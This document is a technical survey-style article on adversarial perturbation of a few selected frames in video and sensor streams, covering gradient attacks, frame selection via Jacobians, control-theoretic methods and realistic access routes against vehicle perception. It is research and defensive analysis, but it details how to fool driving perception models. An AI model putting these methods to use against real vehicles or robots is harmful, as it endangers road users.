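# Adversarial perturbation of selected frames in video and sensor streams

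## The attack and the models it targets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, computed to make the model give a wrong output. Much of the early research dealt with single photographs, but many models take in a stream of data, such as successive images from a dashboard camera, sweeps of a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), or readings from other instruments. Each time step of a stream is a frame, and a model whose output depends on several frames is a temporal model. An attacker can try to mislead a temporal model by altering only a few selected frames. Whether this threatens a vehicle's or robot's perception depends a good deal on what the attacker knows about the model and which part of the system they can reach.

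*Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the attack on a 32-frame clip of a person arranging flowers. The clip comes from Kinetics-400, a collection of short YouTube clips, each labelled with one of 400 human actions. A recognition network labelled the original clip correctly, but labelled it "peeling apples" after only one frame was altered. At 25 or 30 frames a second, that frame is on screen for 40 or 33 milliseconds.

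### The general loop

The attack is a search, and most versions of it share these steps:

1. Choose one or more frames to alter.
2. Change the values in those frames by a small step, in a direction that raises the model's error.
3. Clip the result, so that no value ends up further from its original than the perturbation budget, written ε, allows.
4. Submit the altered sequence to the model and read the output.
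5. Stop if the output is wrong. Otherwise go back to step 2, or to step 1 with different frames, until the allowance of attempts runs out.

*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 video classifiers, runs its attacks this way, with a stopping condition and a cap on iterations. Hwang and colleagues instead take 30 steps, which they found to be enough, and use the final result without testing at each step.

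To write the problem down, let X = (X₁, …, X_T) be a sequence of T frames, y its correct label and f the model. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The perturbation E has the same shape as X. The frame mask M equals 1 throughout every frame that the attacker may alter and 0 throughout every other frame, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The attacker then looks for the E that solves

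maximize L( f(X + M ⊙ E), y ) subject to ‖M ⊙ E‖∞ ≤ ε,

with the added condition that the altered values remain legal pixel values, usually 0 to 255. The mask comes from Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, who devised the first algorithm of this kind, for recurrent networks. If the mask opens k of the T frames, the temporal sparsity, meaning the share of frames left unaltered, is (T − k)/T. One altered frame in 40 gives a sparsity of 97.5%.

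The mask can be given in advance, or the attacker can search for it too. Searching for it is hard because there are 35,960 ways to pick four frames out of 32. Much of the later work is about finding key frames, the ones whose alteration changes the output most, without trying every combination.

### The gradient step

Step 2 needs a direction. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every value in the frame, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using only the sign of each entry and moving every value by the full budget at once:

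x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L).

Their argument for why such a crude step works starts from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, so the effect grows with n even when the budget ε stays fixed. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see individually can add up to a large change in the output.

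Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into a repeated one. They move each value by a small amount α (one unit on the 0–255 scale), clip the result back to within ε of the original, recompute the gradient and go again. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method. Hwang and colleagues apply it to a single frame i, with N steps of size ε/N:

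Xᵢⁿ⁺¹ = Clip_ε { Xᵢⁿ + (ε/N) · sign(∇_{Xᵢ} L(Xⁿ, y)) }.

The loss is computed on the whole clip. The attack changes only frame i, but the direction of the change depends on the contents of the other frames.

The goal as written is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack chooses a wrong label t in advance and takes steps that lower the loss for t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) formulates this as a minimization under the same limit on ε. Targeted attacks are harder and usually more informative. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack on a model with many similar classes may only make it confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Similarly, an untargeted attack on a vehicle's model would succeed whether the model mistook a van for a truck or for empty road.

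All of this assumes a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different inputs (queries), or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. Plinskiy and colleagues allow 20 iterations for iterative white-box attacks and 200 for black-box ones, which gives some idea of how much more work an attack takes without the weights and gradients.

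### Norms, budgets and the fooling rate

The l∞ norm in the constraint is the largest change to any single value. *VCR-Bench* uses a budget of 8/255 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is the same as ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. An l∞ budget does not limit how many frames change, so the mask has to set that limit.

Wei and colleagues use the l₂,₁ norm, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the changes in each frame. If the changes in two frames have lengths 3 and 4, their combined Euclidean length is 5, the same as for a single frame with a change of length 5. The l₂,₁ norm is 7 for the two frames but 5 for the single frame. Minimizing it therefore keeps the total change small and favors leaving whole frames unchanged. Wei and colleagues add the norm to the objective as a penalty with an adjustable weight, so there is no hard limit on the change to any one pixel. Their results are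 therefore not directly comparable with results obtained under such a limit.

The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of attacked inputs whose output becomes wrong. Plinskiy and colleagues count only the videos that the model classified correctly before the attack. One of their models, R(2+1)D, had a clean accuracy of 47%, so if they had included all videos, more than half would have counted as wrong without any attack. The fooling rate also requires a fixed list of labels, but some newer driving models describe the scene in sentences. For these, *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) measures success by how far the meaning of the text shifts, which requires a judgement about how large a shift is enough.

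### How temporal models combine frames

What one altered frame can do depends on how the model puts its frames together, and there are several ways of doing this.

The simplest way to classify a video is to score frames separately and average the scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, divide a video into K equal segments, take a short snippet from each, run the same convolutional network on every snippet and average the class scores, so each snippet has a weight of 1/K. At test time they use 25 snippets. If the correct class leads by 5 points in every snippet, altering one snippet changes the result only if it shifts that snippet's margin by more than 125 points. Altering frames outside the sample has no effect. They also tried using each class's highest score from any snippet, which lets a single altered snippet put a wrong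 class on top. Averaging also ignores the order of frames, and Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that such a model cannot tell opening a door from closing one.

A recurrent network keeps the order. In the design of Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, a convolutional network turns each frame into a vector xₜ, and a recurrent network uses it to update a hidden state, the set of numbers carried from one frame to the next. In the basic form,

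hₜ = g(W_xh xₜ + W_hh hₜ₋₁ + b),

where the W are learned weights, b is a learned offset and g is a fixed nonlinear function. A change in frame t alters hₜ and, through W_hh, can alter every later state. Donahue and colleagues in fact use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which adds a memory cell with learned gates that control how much old content to keep and how much new content to let in. It matters, too, where one reads off the answer. They average the label probabilities over all frames, whereas Carreira and Zisserman, in their own version, use only the output at the last frame. In that version a change to an early frame can only matter by way of the carried state.

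Three-dimensional convolution treats time much like height and width. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, use filters that cover three consecutive frames and a 3-by-3 patch of each. Pooling between the layers merges neighbouring time steps, reducing 16 frames to 8, then 4, 2 and 1. Carreira and Zisserman built a deeper network of this type, I3D, by copying the filters of an image classifier along the time axis. In one of its late layers each unit depends on 99 frames, more than the 64 in a training snippet, so any frame in the snippet can in principle affect the output. The frames need not have equal influence, because when filters advance two frames at a time, some frames line up with large weights and others with small ones. Hwang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness they found to this uneven weighting.

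Two-rate networks sample frames unevenly by design. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that runs two convolutional networks side by side on the same clip. In the paper's worked example, the clip has 64 raw frames. The slow pathway takes every sixteenth frame, or four in total, and extracts detailed appearance. The fast pathway takes every second frame, or 32 in total, and captures motion with an eighth as many channels. Connections at several depths feed the fast pathway's features into the slow one. Half of the raw frames never enter the network, while a few enter both pathways, so an attacker who knows the sampling pattern can use it to choose which frames to perturb first.

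In a model that uses attention, the weight given to each frame depends on the content of the frames. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) describes a model that cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For every patch, the model computes similarity scores with other patches, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted sum of the patches' features. The variant that worked best first compares a patch with those at the same position in the other frames, then with those in its own frame. An altered frame can affect the result both through the features it contributes and by drawing weight away from the clean frames, whereas under averaging with fixed weights it can do so only through its features.

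Plinskiy and colleagues think these differences show up under attack. On 100 Kinetics-400 videos, the average fooling rate ranged from 49.5% for TAdaFormer, which adapts its treatment of time to the content, to 76.9% for R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional model. They conclude that how a model aggregates frames matters more than whether it is convolutional or attention-based. This is plausible, but the 19 models compared also differ in training data, size and preprocessing, and the attack budget limited the change to each value but not the number of frames changed. The results are therefore at best indirect evidence about attacks on a few frames.

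Many Kinetics-400 clips can be recognized from appearance alone. Bertasius and colleagues found that a model with no attention across time reached 76.9% accuracy on the dataset, against 78.0% for their best scheme. On Something-Something-V2, where the order of events matters more, the two approaches scored 36.6% and 59.5%, respectively. An attack that succeeds on Kinetics-400 therefore may not disrupt how a model processes motion, which is a large part of what a driving system needs to estimate.

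### Why alter only a few frames

One reason to perturb only selected frames is to reduce computation, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) gives as the motive for sparse attacks. Wei and colleagues timed one iteration at 2.85 seconds for all 40 frames of a video and 0.09 seconds for a single frame. They saved time by computing the perturbation on a shortened video and then putting the altered frames back into the full one. This suits a recurrent network, which accepts sequences of any length. A network that needs all 32 frames before it gives any output must still process all 32 at every iteration, so restricting the perturbation to selected frames saves much less time.

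Black-box attacks are limited by the number of queries they can make. Estimating a gradient over 32 full frames involves 4.8 million values, compared with about 150,000 for one frame. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a line of attacks that train a software agent to pick key frames, or patches within them, to reduce the number of queries. Picking them also takes queries, so the saving is smaller than the drop in values suggests.

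In the test by Hwang and colleagues, viewers could often spot a strongly altered frame when it was shown as a still image, but hardly ever when it appeared in the moving clip.

Concentrating the perturbation in fewer frames can weaken the attack, though. The possible effect in the linear argument is εmn, so cutting n from 32 frames to one cuts the effect to 1/32, unless the attacker raises ε or finds a frame with unusually large weights. Wei and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Altering all 40 frames fooled their network every time, with a mean absolute change per pixel of 0.07. Altering eight also fooled it every time, but the mean change rose to 0.61. With four frames the fooling rate was 91.8%, and with one frame it was 59.7% at a mean change of 1.93. The attacker can leave many frames unaltered without lowering the fooling rate, as long as larger changes to the remaining frames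 go unnoticed.

### Three kinds of access

The loop works only if the attacker can put chosen values into chosen frames. How realistic this is depends on the attacker's position relative to the sensor.

The attack is realistic against a stored file, because the attacker holds the whole clip, can set any pixel of any frame and can repeat the loop without time pressure. The flower-arranging clip and a video altered to pass an automatic moderation filter are both examples. A vehicle's perception system, however, processes data as it arrives.

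To edit a live data stream, the attacker has to sit between the sensor and the computer that processes its output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes this man-in-the-middle interference from pixel changes computed after capture and from changes to the surroundings. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) rates many variants as needing only low to medium capability, such as access to an exposed communication interface. The attacker can still choose frames and control individual pixels but, as in other online attacks, cannot change past frames or see future ones. At 30 frames a second, the attacker has 33 milliseconds to act on each frame. Hwang and colleagues add that the attacker may not know at which frame the model starts its clip, so a perturbation meant for the 31st position could land on any other.

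The third possibility is to change the scene before the sensor records it, with a printed patch, a painted vehicle or a projected image. This requires no intrusion into the victim's system. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker only attaches a fixed pattern to their own car, after computing it on the victim's perception model or a substitute. However, the attacker has less precise control over what the sensor records. Kurakin and colleagues showed that many perturbed images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but stressed that an attacker working through a camera cannot count on setting individual pixels. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of driving scenarios, calls pixel-by-pixel changes infeasible in physical attacks. Attackers instead optimize a patch or camouflage to work over a range of viewing conditions, and they generally accept that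 people will be able to see it.

They also lose most of their control over the mask. A patch appears in every frame captured while it is in the camera's view. The projector attack in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* displays the false image for eight seconds, which would be 240 consecutive frames at 30 frames a second. Light sources could be more selective, and *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, includes infrared light aimed at cameras. But the attacker would have to time the flash to the camera's exposure to alter one frame without affecting the frames around it.

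## Mathematical analysis: how a change in one frame reaches the output

An attacker who can alter only a few frames wants to choose the ones that most affect the output. If the changes are small, the attacker can estimate each frame's effect on a recurrent network from the weights and a single clip, by computing the derivative of the output at step j with respect to the input frame at step i.

### Unfolding the network

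The chain rule cannot be applied directly to the loop that carries the hidden state from one step to the next. Training algorithms had long handled this by unfolding the loop, and *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used the same method to compute attacks. Unfolding replaces the loop with one copy of the network per time step, all with the same weights, and each copy passes its state to the next. The result is a deep network without loops, with one layer per frame.

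Write the state update as hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the input at step t, and the output as oₜ = G(hₜ). Frame i enters the unfolded network in one place and reaches oⱼ through the states hᵢ to hⱼ. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along this path:

∂oⱼ/∂xᵢ = (∂oⱼ/∂hⱼ) · Jⱼ · Jⱼ₋₁ ⋯ Jᵢ₊₁ · (∂hᵢ/∂xᵢ), where Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁.

Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix holding the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. The rightmost factor measures how strongly frame i affects the state when the frame arrives, and the leftmost measures how strongly the output depends on the state. The j − i state-to-state Jacobians between them carry the change forward in time. If i is later than j, the derivative is zero. If a convolutional network computes xᵢ from the pixels, the product has one more factor on the right, the derivative of xᵢ with respect to the pixels.

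The derivatives of every output j with respect to every input frame i form the input-output Jacobian. If a classifier gives one answer at the end of a clip, only the derivatives of the last output matter. That output can be taken as the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. To first order, changing every value in frame i by up to ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the margin's derivatives with respect to that frame. One backward pass through the unfolded network gives this sum for every frame, and the attacker can start with the frame that has the largest sum.

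### Fading, persistence and growth

The change in a frame's influence with distance depends on the product of Jacobians in the middle. Suppose the state is a single number and every Jacobian equals w. A change made n frames ago then has wⁿ times the effect of the same change made now. Over 30 frames, or one second of video, w = 0.8 leaves about 0.1% of the effect and w = 0.99 leaves 74%, while w = 1.05 multiplies it by 4.3.

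Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) worked out the conditions for matrices in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied training, where the same product carries the error signal backwards, but the algebra is the same for a perturbation travelling forwards. In the basic network of the previous section, Jₜ = Dₜ W_hh, where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the nonlinear function g at step t. If W_hh stretches no vector by more than a factor s, and the slope of g never exceeds γ, then each Jacobian stretches a change by at most sγ. When sγ is below 1, the influence of frame i shrinks at least as fast as (sγ)ʲ⁻ⁱ. Since γ is 1 for the tanh function and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid, growth requires s to exceed 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid.

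When this kind of bound stays above 1, the product can grow exponentially but does not have to, so *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) goes too far in describing it as expanding exponentially. A tanh unit close to its limit of 1 or −1 has a slope near zero, and a change passing through it almost vanishes however large the weights are. The slopes also depend on the clip. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) treats Jₜ as a random matrix because it varies with the current input and the previous state. A frame position that matters a great deal in one video can therefore hardly matter in another.

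A change that eventually dies out can still grow over a short clip. Pascanu and colleagues state their condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W_hh, but their proof bounds the norm of W_hh, the stretching factor s, which can be much larger. Consider a linear network with two state entries, where each step halves both entries and also adds ten times the second entry to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every change eventually dies out. But a change of 1 in the second entry becomes a change of 10 in the first after one frame, and is still about 3 after five frames. This may be enough for an attacker who needs to influence only the next few outputs.

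Gates can keep the product from fading. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, write out the Jacobian for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its update is

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ φ(yₜ),

where the update gate zₜ, with entries between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state to keep, and φ(yₜ) is new content computed from the old state and the current input. The Jacobian is

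Jₜ = Z + (1 − Z) Φ′ U_h (R + H R′ U_r) + (H − Φ) Z′ U_z.

Z, H and Φ are diagonal matrices of the update gate, the old state and the new content. R holds the reset gate, which scales the old state before it enters the new content. Primes denote derivatives, and the U are recurrent weights. Z is the part of a change that the network copies directly into the next state. The middle term is the change's effect through the new content, and the last term is its effect through the update gate, which also depends on the old state. When zₜ is close to 1, Jₜ is close to the identity matrix and a perturbation persists with little loss. This persistence is useful in normal operation, for instance to keep track of a pedestrian who passes behind a parked van.

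Can and colleagues found that strengthening the weights into the update gate moves more eigenvalues close to 1, so a change fades slowly in more directions. Their networks had random weights and no varying input, so how far a perturbation travels in a trained video network still has to be measured.

### Five frames worked through

A small example makes the choice of frame concrete. Let the state be a single number that starts at zero and follows

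hₜ = 0.8 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

over five frames, and let the label be the sign of h₅. The clean inputs are 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which keep the state at exactly 1.0 throughout. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.6 and wants h₅ to become negative.

Every Jacobian is 0.8, so frame i has a weight of 0.8⁵⁻ⁱ in h₅. The table lists the weights and the largest shift that changing each frame can cause. The columns on the right apply if the label is instead the sign of the average of the five states.

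| Frame | Weight in h₅ | Largest shift in h₅ | Weight in the average | Largest shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.246 | 0.672 | 0.403 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.307 | 0.590 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.384 | 0.488 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.120 |

If the attacker perturbs frame 5 first, h₅ falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Perturbing frame 4 as well lowers it to −0.08, so two frames are enough to flip the label. If the attacker starts with frame 1 and works forward, h₅ falls to 0.754, 0.447, 0.063 and then −0.417, so flipping the label takes four frames.

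Averaging the five states reverses the ranking of the frames. Frame 1 contributes to all five states, with weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and 0.4096, which add up to 3.3616, or 0.672 after division by five. Frame 5 contributes only to h₅ and has a weight of 0.2, so frame 1 counts 3.36 times as much. The clean average is also 1.0. An attacker who starts with the earliest frame now needs to alter three frames to make the average negative. An attacker who starts with the latest needs to alter all five, because altering four leaves the average at 0.017.

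The best frame to perturb therefore depends on how the model reads out its answer, even when the recurrence and the clip are the same. It also depends on the recurrent factor. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.8 and h₅ were still 1.0, all frames would have equal weight in h₅, and perturbing any two would flip the label. If the factor were 1.25, frame 1 would have a weight of 2.44, and perturbing it alone would flip the label.

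Frame 1 has an advantage under averaging partly because the clip is short. With 100 frames and the same factor of 0.8, nearly all frames would have almost the same weight, because the influence of each would fade almost to zero well before the end. Only about the last ten would have noticeably less weight.

Trained networks show a similar pattern. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at each word in bidirectional LSTMs. When the classifier used only the final state of each direction, gradients in the middle of the text fell to the order of 10⁻⁶ early in training. The gap narrowed with further training, but a model trained on 1,000 reviews still had a middle gradient only 0.005 times the one at the end when it reached 95% training accuracy. Pooling the states from all positions made the gradients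 nearly equal. The researchers also padded reviews with unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Averaging all the states gave little protection against the padding, while taking the maximum or an attention-weighted sum gave much more. Equal gradients therefore leave an attacker without an obviously best position, but they do not make a model robust.

State space models are a newer kind of recurrent model, in which the matrix that carries the state forward is usually diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that influence within one layer decays exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest entry. They also fed small images to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels, added random noise to either end, and read the output after the last pixel. For Mamba, a widely used state space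 model, noise on the last 32 pixels cut accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A transformer, a model built on attention, was more sensitive to noise at the start, which cost it 23% of its accuracy, than to noise at the end, which cost it 8%.

The contrast fits the theory, but H3, another model of the same family, lost only 13% when noise was added at the end, so the decay does not determine the size of the damage. The noise was also random, and an optimized perturbation might exploit the early pixels better. Wang, Cai and colleagues propose fixing one entry of the matrix at 1 so that the model retains distant information, but this would also make it retain information from an altered frame.

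### The 2016 algorithm, line by line

Papernot and colleagues applied the input-output Jacobian to an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each word is one time step, and the network represents it by an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the model f on the review x and record the label y.
2. Make a working copy x* of the review.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 6 for as long as f gives x* the label y.
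4. Select a word position i in x*.
5. Search the dictionary for the word z that makes the signs of x*[i] − z agree best with the signs of J(x)[i, y], the derivative of the score for y with respect to word i.
6. Put that word in position i.
7. End the loop when the label changes.
8. Return x*.

The main step is line 5, which chooses the replacement word. Where the derivative is positive, increasing that number in the embedding raises the score for the current label, so the attacker wants a replacement with a lower number, which makes x*[i] − z positive there as well. This is the sign trick of Goodfellow and colleagues with an extra restriction. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in any direction, but can only replace a word with one of the 10,000 in the dictionary. The search matches directions and ignores distance, so it has no equivalent of the budget ε.

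Line 4 does not specify how to select the word. An attacker trying to change as few words as possible would rank positions by the size of their derivatives, but the algorithm would also run with random choices. Line 5 computes the Jacobian at the original review, even after several words have changed, so the signs can be out of date. Iterative attacks on images avoid this by recomputing the gradient after every step. The loop may also never stop.

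In the experiment, the attack did stop. Changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews averaging 71.06 words, a temporal sparsity of 87%, made the model misclassify all 2,000 reviews. In one review, replacing the first word with "Excellent" was enough. However, these were the model's training reviews. Before the attack, it classified all of them correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had overfitted. New reviews could well require a different number of changes, which the paper does not report. The model also averaged its states over all words before classifying, so the result does not carry over directly to a network that uses only its last state.

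A second experiment by Papernot and colleagues is closer to the problem of choosing frames. They trained a small recurrent network to turn sequences of ten steps into other sequences of ten steps, using synthetic data in which each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To change a chosen output step, they looked for input steps where the derivative of that output was large and the derivatives of the other outputs were small. In their example, they altered output steps 5 and 8 by making large changes only to input steps 4 and 6, which matches the one-step and two-step lags in the data. They show this for a single sequence and leave a quantitative test to later work.

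### The attack as a control problem

The methods so far need the entire clip before they can compute a derivative. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. They treat the hidden state as the system and the perturbation as the steering input.

They define a function V(h) that shrinks as the state approaches the region belonging to the correct label, so the attacker wants V to be large at the final time T. The perturbation δ then solves

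minimize −V(h(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ δ(s)ᵀ R δ(s) ds, subject to dh/dt = f(h, x + δ).

The integral penalizes large perturbations, and R sets the strength of the penalty. Standard control software can solve the problem. The formulation uses continuous time for convenience and passes δ through a tanh function to keep it within a budget.

A greedy method requires less computation by considering only the current time step. At each step, the attacker changes the input by α · sign(∇ₕV · ∇ₓf), the direction that raises V fastest. This needs one Jacobian per step, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. It also uses no future inputs, unlike attacks that must guess future frames. Each step starts from a state already shifted by earlier changes, so the perturbations build on one another. Deka and colleagues compared the greedy and optimal methods on a sine wave fed to a GRU with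 two state entries. The two perturbations switched sign at about the same times, and both produced the wrong label with over 94% confidence. This result is encouraging for the greedy method, but it comes from one input to a tiny network.

They also used a slower variant of the rule to attack a GRU that recognizes six activities from accelerometer and gyroscope readings. With changes of at most 0.15 to any reading, the GRU mislabeled all the sitting and standing signals they tried, but only 21% of the lying-down signals. When they aimed for a particular label, they changed standing to sitting every time but never to lying down.

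All these perturbations alter every time step. The penalty in the control problem favours spreading the change out, because it squares the perturbation. Splitting one change of size 1 into ten changes of 0.1 reduces the total penalty from 1 to 0.1. To find key frames this way, an attacker would have to restrict δ to a few steps or use a different penalty, such as the l₂,₁ norm of Wei and colleagues.

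### When a perturbation is guaranteed to exist

The control approach also leads to an existence proof. Let e be the difference between the perturbed state and the clean one. Deka and colleagues show that it follows

de/dt = A e + B δ,

where A and B are averages of the state and input Jacobians between the clean and perturbed values. The proof relies on the matrix measure,

μ(M) = lim (‖I + θM‖ − 1)/θ as θ falls to 0,

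which bounds how fast a system governed by M can grow and, unlike a norm, can be negative. If μ(−A) is negative at all times and for all differences e, then any separation between the two states keeps growing, even if the attacker does nothing further. Under this condition, Theorem 1 guarantees that some perturbation drives the states steadily apart.

Theorem 3 covers a version that the attacker can compute in real time. It also requires that Bᵀe, with B taken at zero perturbation, be zero only when e is zero, so that the input can always increase an existing difference. A network with as many inputs as state entries usually meets this requirement, but one with fewer inputs cannot, such as the activity recognizer with its 9 input readings and 50 state entries.

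The theorem's guarantee applies to the states but not to the label, because two states can move apart in a direction that does not affect the read-out. An attack can also succeed when the condition on A does not hold. In the five-frame example, A is proportional to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so μ(−A) is positive and the theorem does not apply, but changing two frames still flips the label.

A network with bounded states also cannot satisfy the condition for long. Tanh states lie between −1 and 1, so two states can differ by at most 2 in any entry. A difference of 0.01 that grew by 5% per frame would reach that limit after 109 frames, less than four seconds at 30 frames a second. For a single tanh unit with recurrent weight U and a combined input and bias c, the condition in the paper becomes cosh²(Uh + c) < U for every h between −1 and 1. At one end of that range the left side is at least 1 + U², which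 is greater than U, so the condition cannot hold over the whole range. With U = 2 and c = 0, for example, it holds only for h between −0.44 and 0.44.

### What a local analysis misses

For the same unit, hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), predictions based on the derivative can be badly wrong. With inputs of zero, the unit settles at either 0.957 or −0.957, where the Jacobian is 0.17, so the linear analysis predicts that any change shrinks by five-sixths per frame. Suppose the unit is at 0.957 and the attacker changes one input by −1.90. The state drops almost to zero and then climbs back. If the change is −1.93 instead, the state drops just below zero and continues to −0.957, where it stays. Ten frames later, the linear analysis predicts a remaining effect of a few billionths, but the actual difference is 1.9.

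Pascanu and colleagues describe this as crossing the boundary between two basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to different resting states. The Jacobian at the clean input does not show how far away the boundary is, so a small derivative does not prove safety. A proof needs bounds that hold for all perturbations within a limit, such as those that *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) computes for recurrent networks.

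An update gate at 0.99 has a slope of 0.0099, so a small change in the input barely moves it, and the linear analysis treats it as fixed. A large enough change can still push the gate close to zero and erase what the state held. In *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020) found that in large random networks with gates, a constant input can abruptly push a stable network into chaotic activity, and a stable resting state can exist alongside long chaotic transients. In the second case, the eigenvalues at the resting state would show that small changes die out, but a perturbation that moved the network far enough from that state could have erratic effects for a long time. It is unclear whether trained driving models come near these conditions.

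Attention has a different structure. Information from one frame can reach any other in a single layer, so the Jacobian is a product over layers and does not have to fade with distance in time. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, writes the derivative of the output at position i with respect to the input at position j, for one layer, as

∂hᵢ(out)/∂hⱼ(in) = δᵢⱼ I + aᵢⱼ W_V W_O + (Σₖ (∂aᵢₖ/∂hⱼ) vₖ) W_O.

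Here δᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, vₖ is the feature vector from position k, and W_V and W_O are learned weights. The first term is the residual connection, which copies the input past the layer. The second term carries the features of frame j, and the final sum accounts for the redistribution of attention.

Linear analysis can greatly underestimate how much a change in one frame's similarity score shifts the weights. If 32 frames have equal scores, each has a weight of 3.1%. When one score rises by 5, the linear estimate, based on the derivative, is that the frame's weight rises to 18%. The softmax function that converts scores into weights actually gives it 83%, leaving 17% for the 31 clean frames together.

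Theories of which positions matter most in transformers largely leave this effect out. Chowdhury derives an exact formula for a network with random weights, where the redistribution term vanishes as the network gets wider. In models where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, early positions gain influence with depth because they feed into every later one, while residual connections favour the last position, leaving the middle with the least influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already traced the preference for early positions to this one-way attention. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of the residual path in each layer and compared their predictions with measured influence in 30 model-dataset combinations. The average discrepancy was 0.09,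 against 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

The agreement is good, but it concerns language models and averages over many texts. The video model of Bertasius and colleagues compares each frame with both earlier and later ones, so the argument about one-way attention does not apply to it. Averaging also hides how influence depends on content. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, a trained model showed sharp peaks of influence at the joins, but the same model with random weights did not. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient for the actual clip instead of relying on averages.

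## Experiments with full access to the model and the whole clip

An attacker who has the model's weights and a stored clip can compute exact gradients, see every later frame before altering an early one, and rerun the clip as often as needed. Many early experiments on video gave the attacker all these advantages, so they show how much a few altered frames can do under ideal conditions. They also produced two explanations of why so few frames are enough: the memory of recurrent networks and the way convolutional networks sample their input.

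### Early frames and recurrent networks

Wei and colleagues tested their sparse attack on UCF101, a dataset of 13,320 short videos showing 101 kinds of action. They used 40-frame clips and networks like that of Donahue and colleagues, in which a recurrent layer reads the output of a convolutional network. For each clip, the attack looks for the perturbation E that solves

minimize λ‖M ⊙ E‖₂,₁ − log(1 − p),

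where M is the frame mask, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. While p is close to 1, the second term is large and the optimizer works mainly on reducing it. Once p has fallen to 0.1, that term is only 0.11, and the penalty starts to shrink the perturbation.

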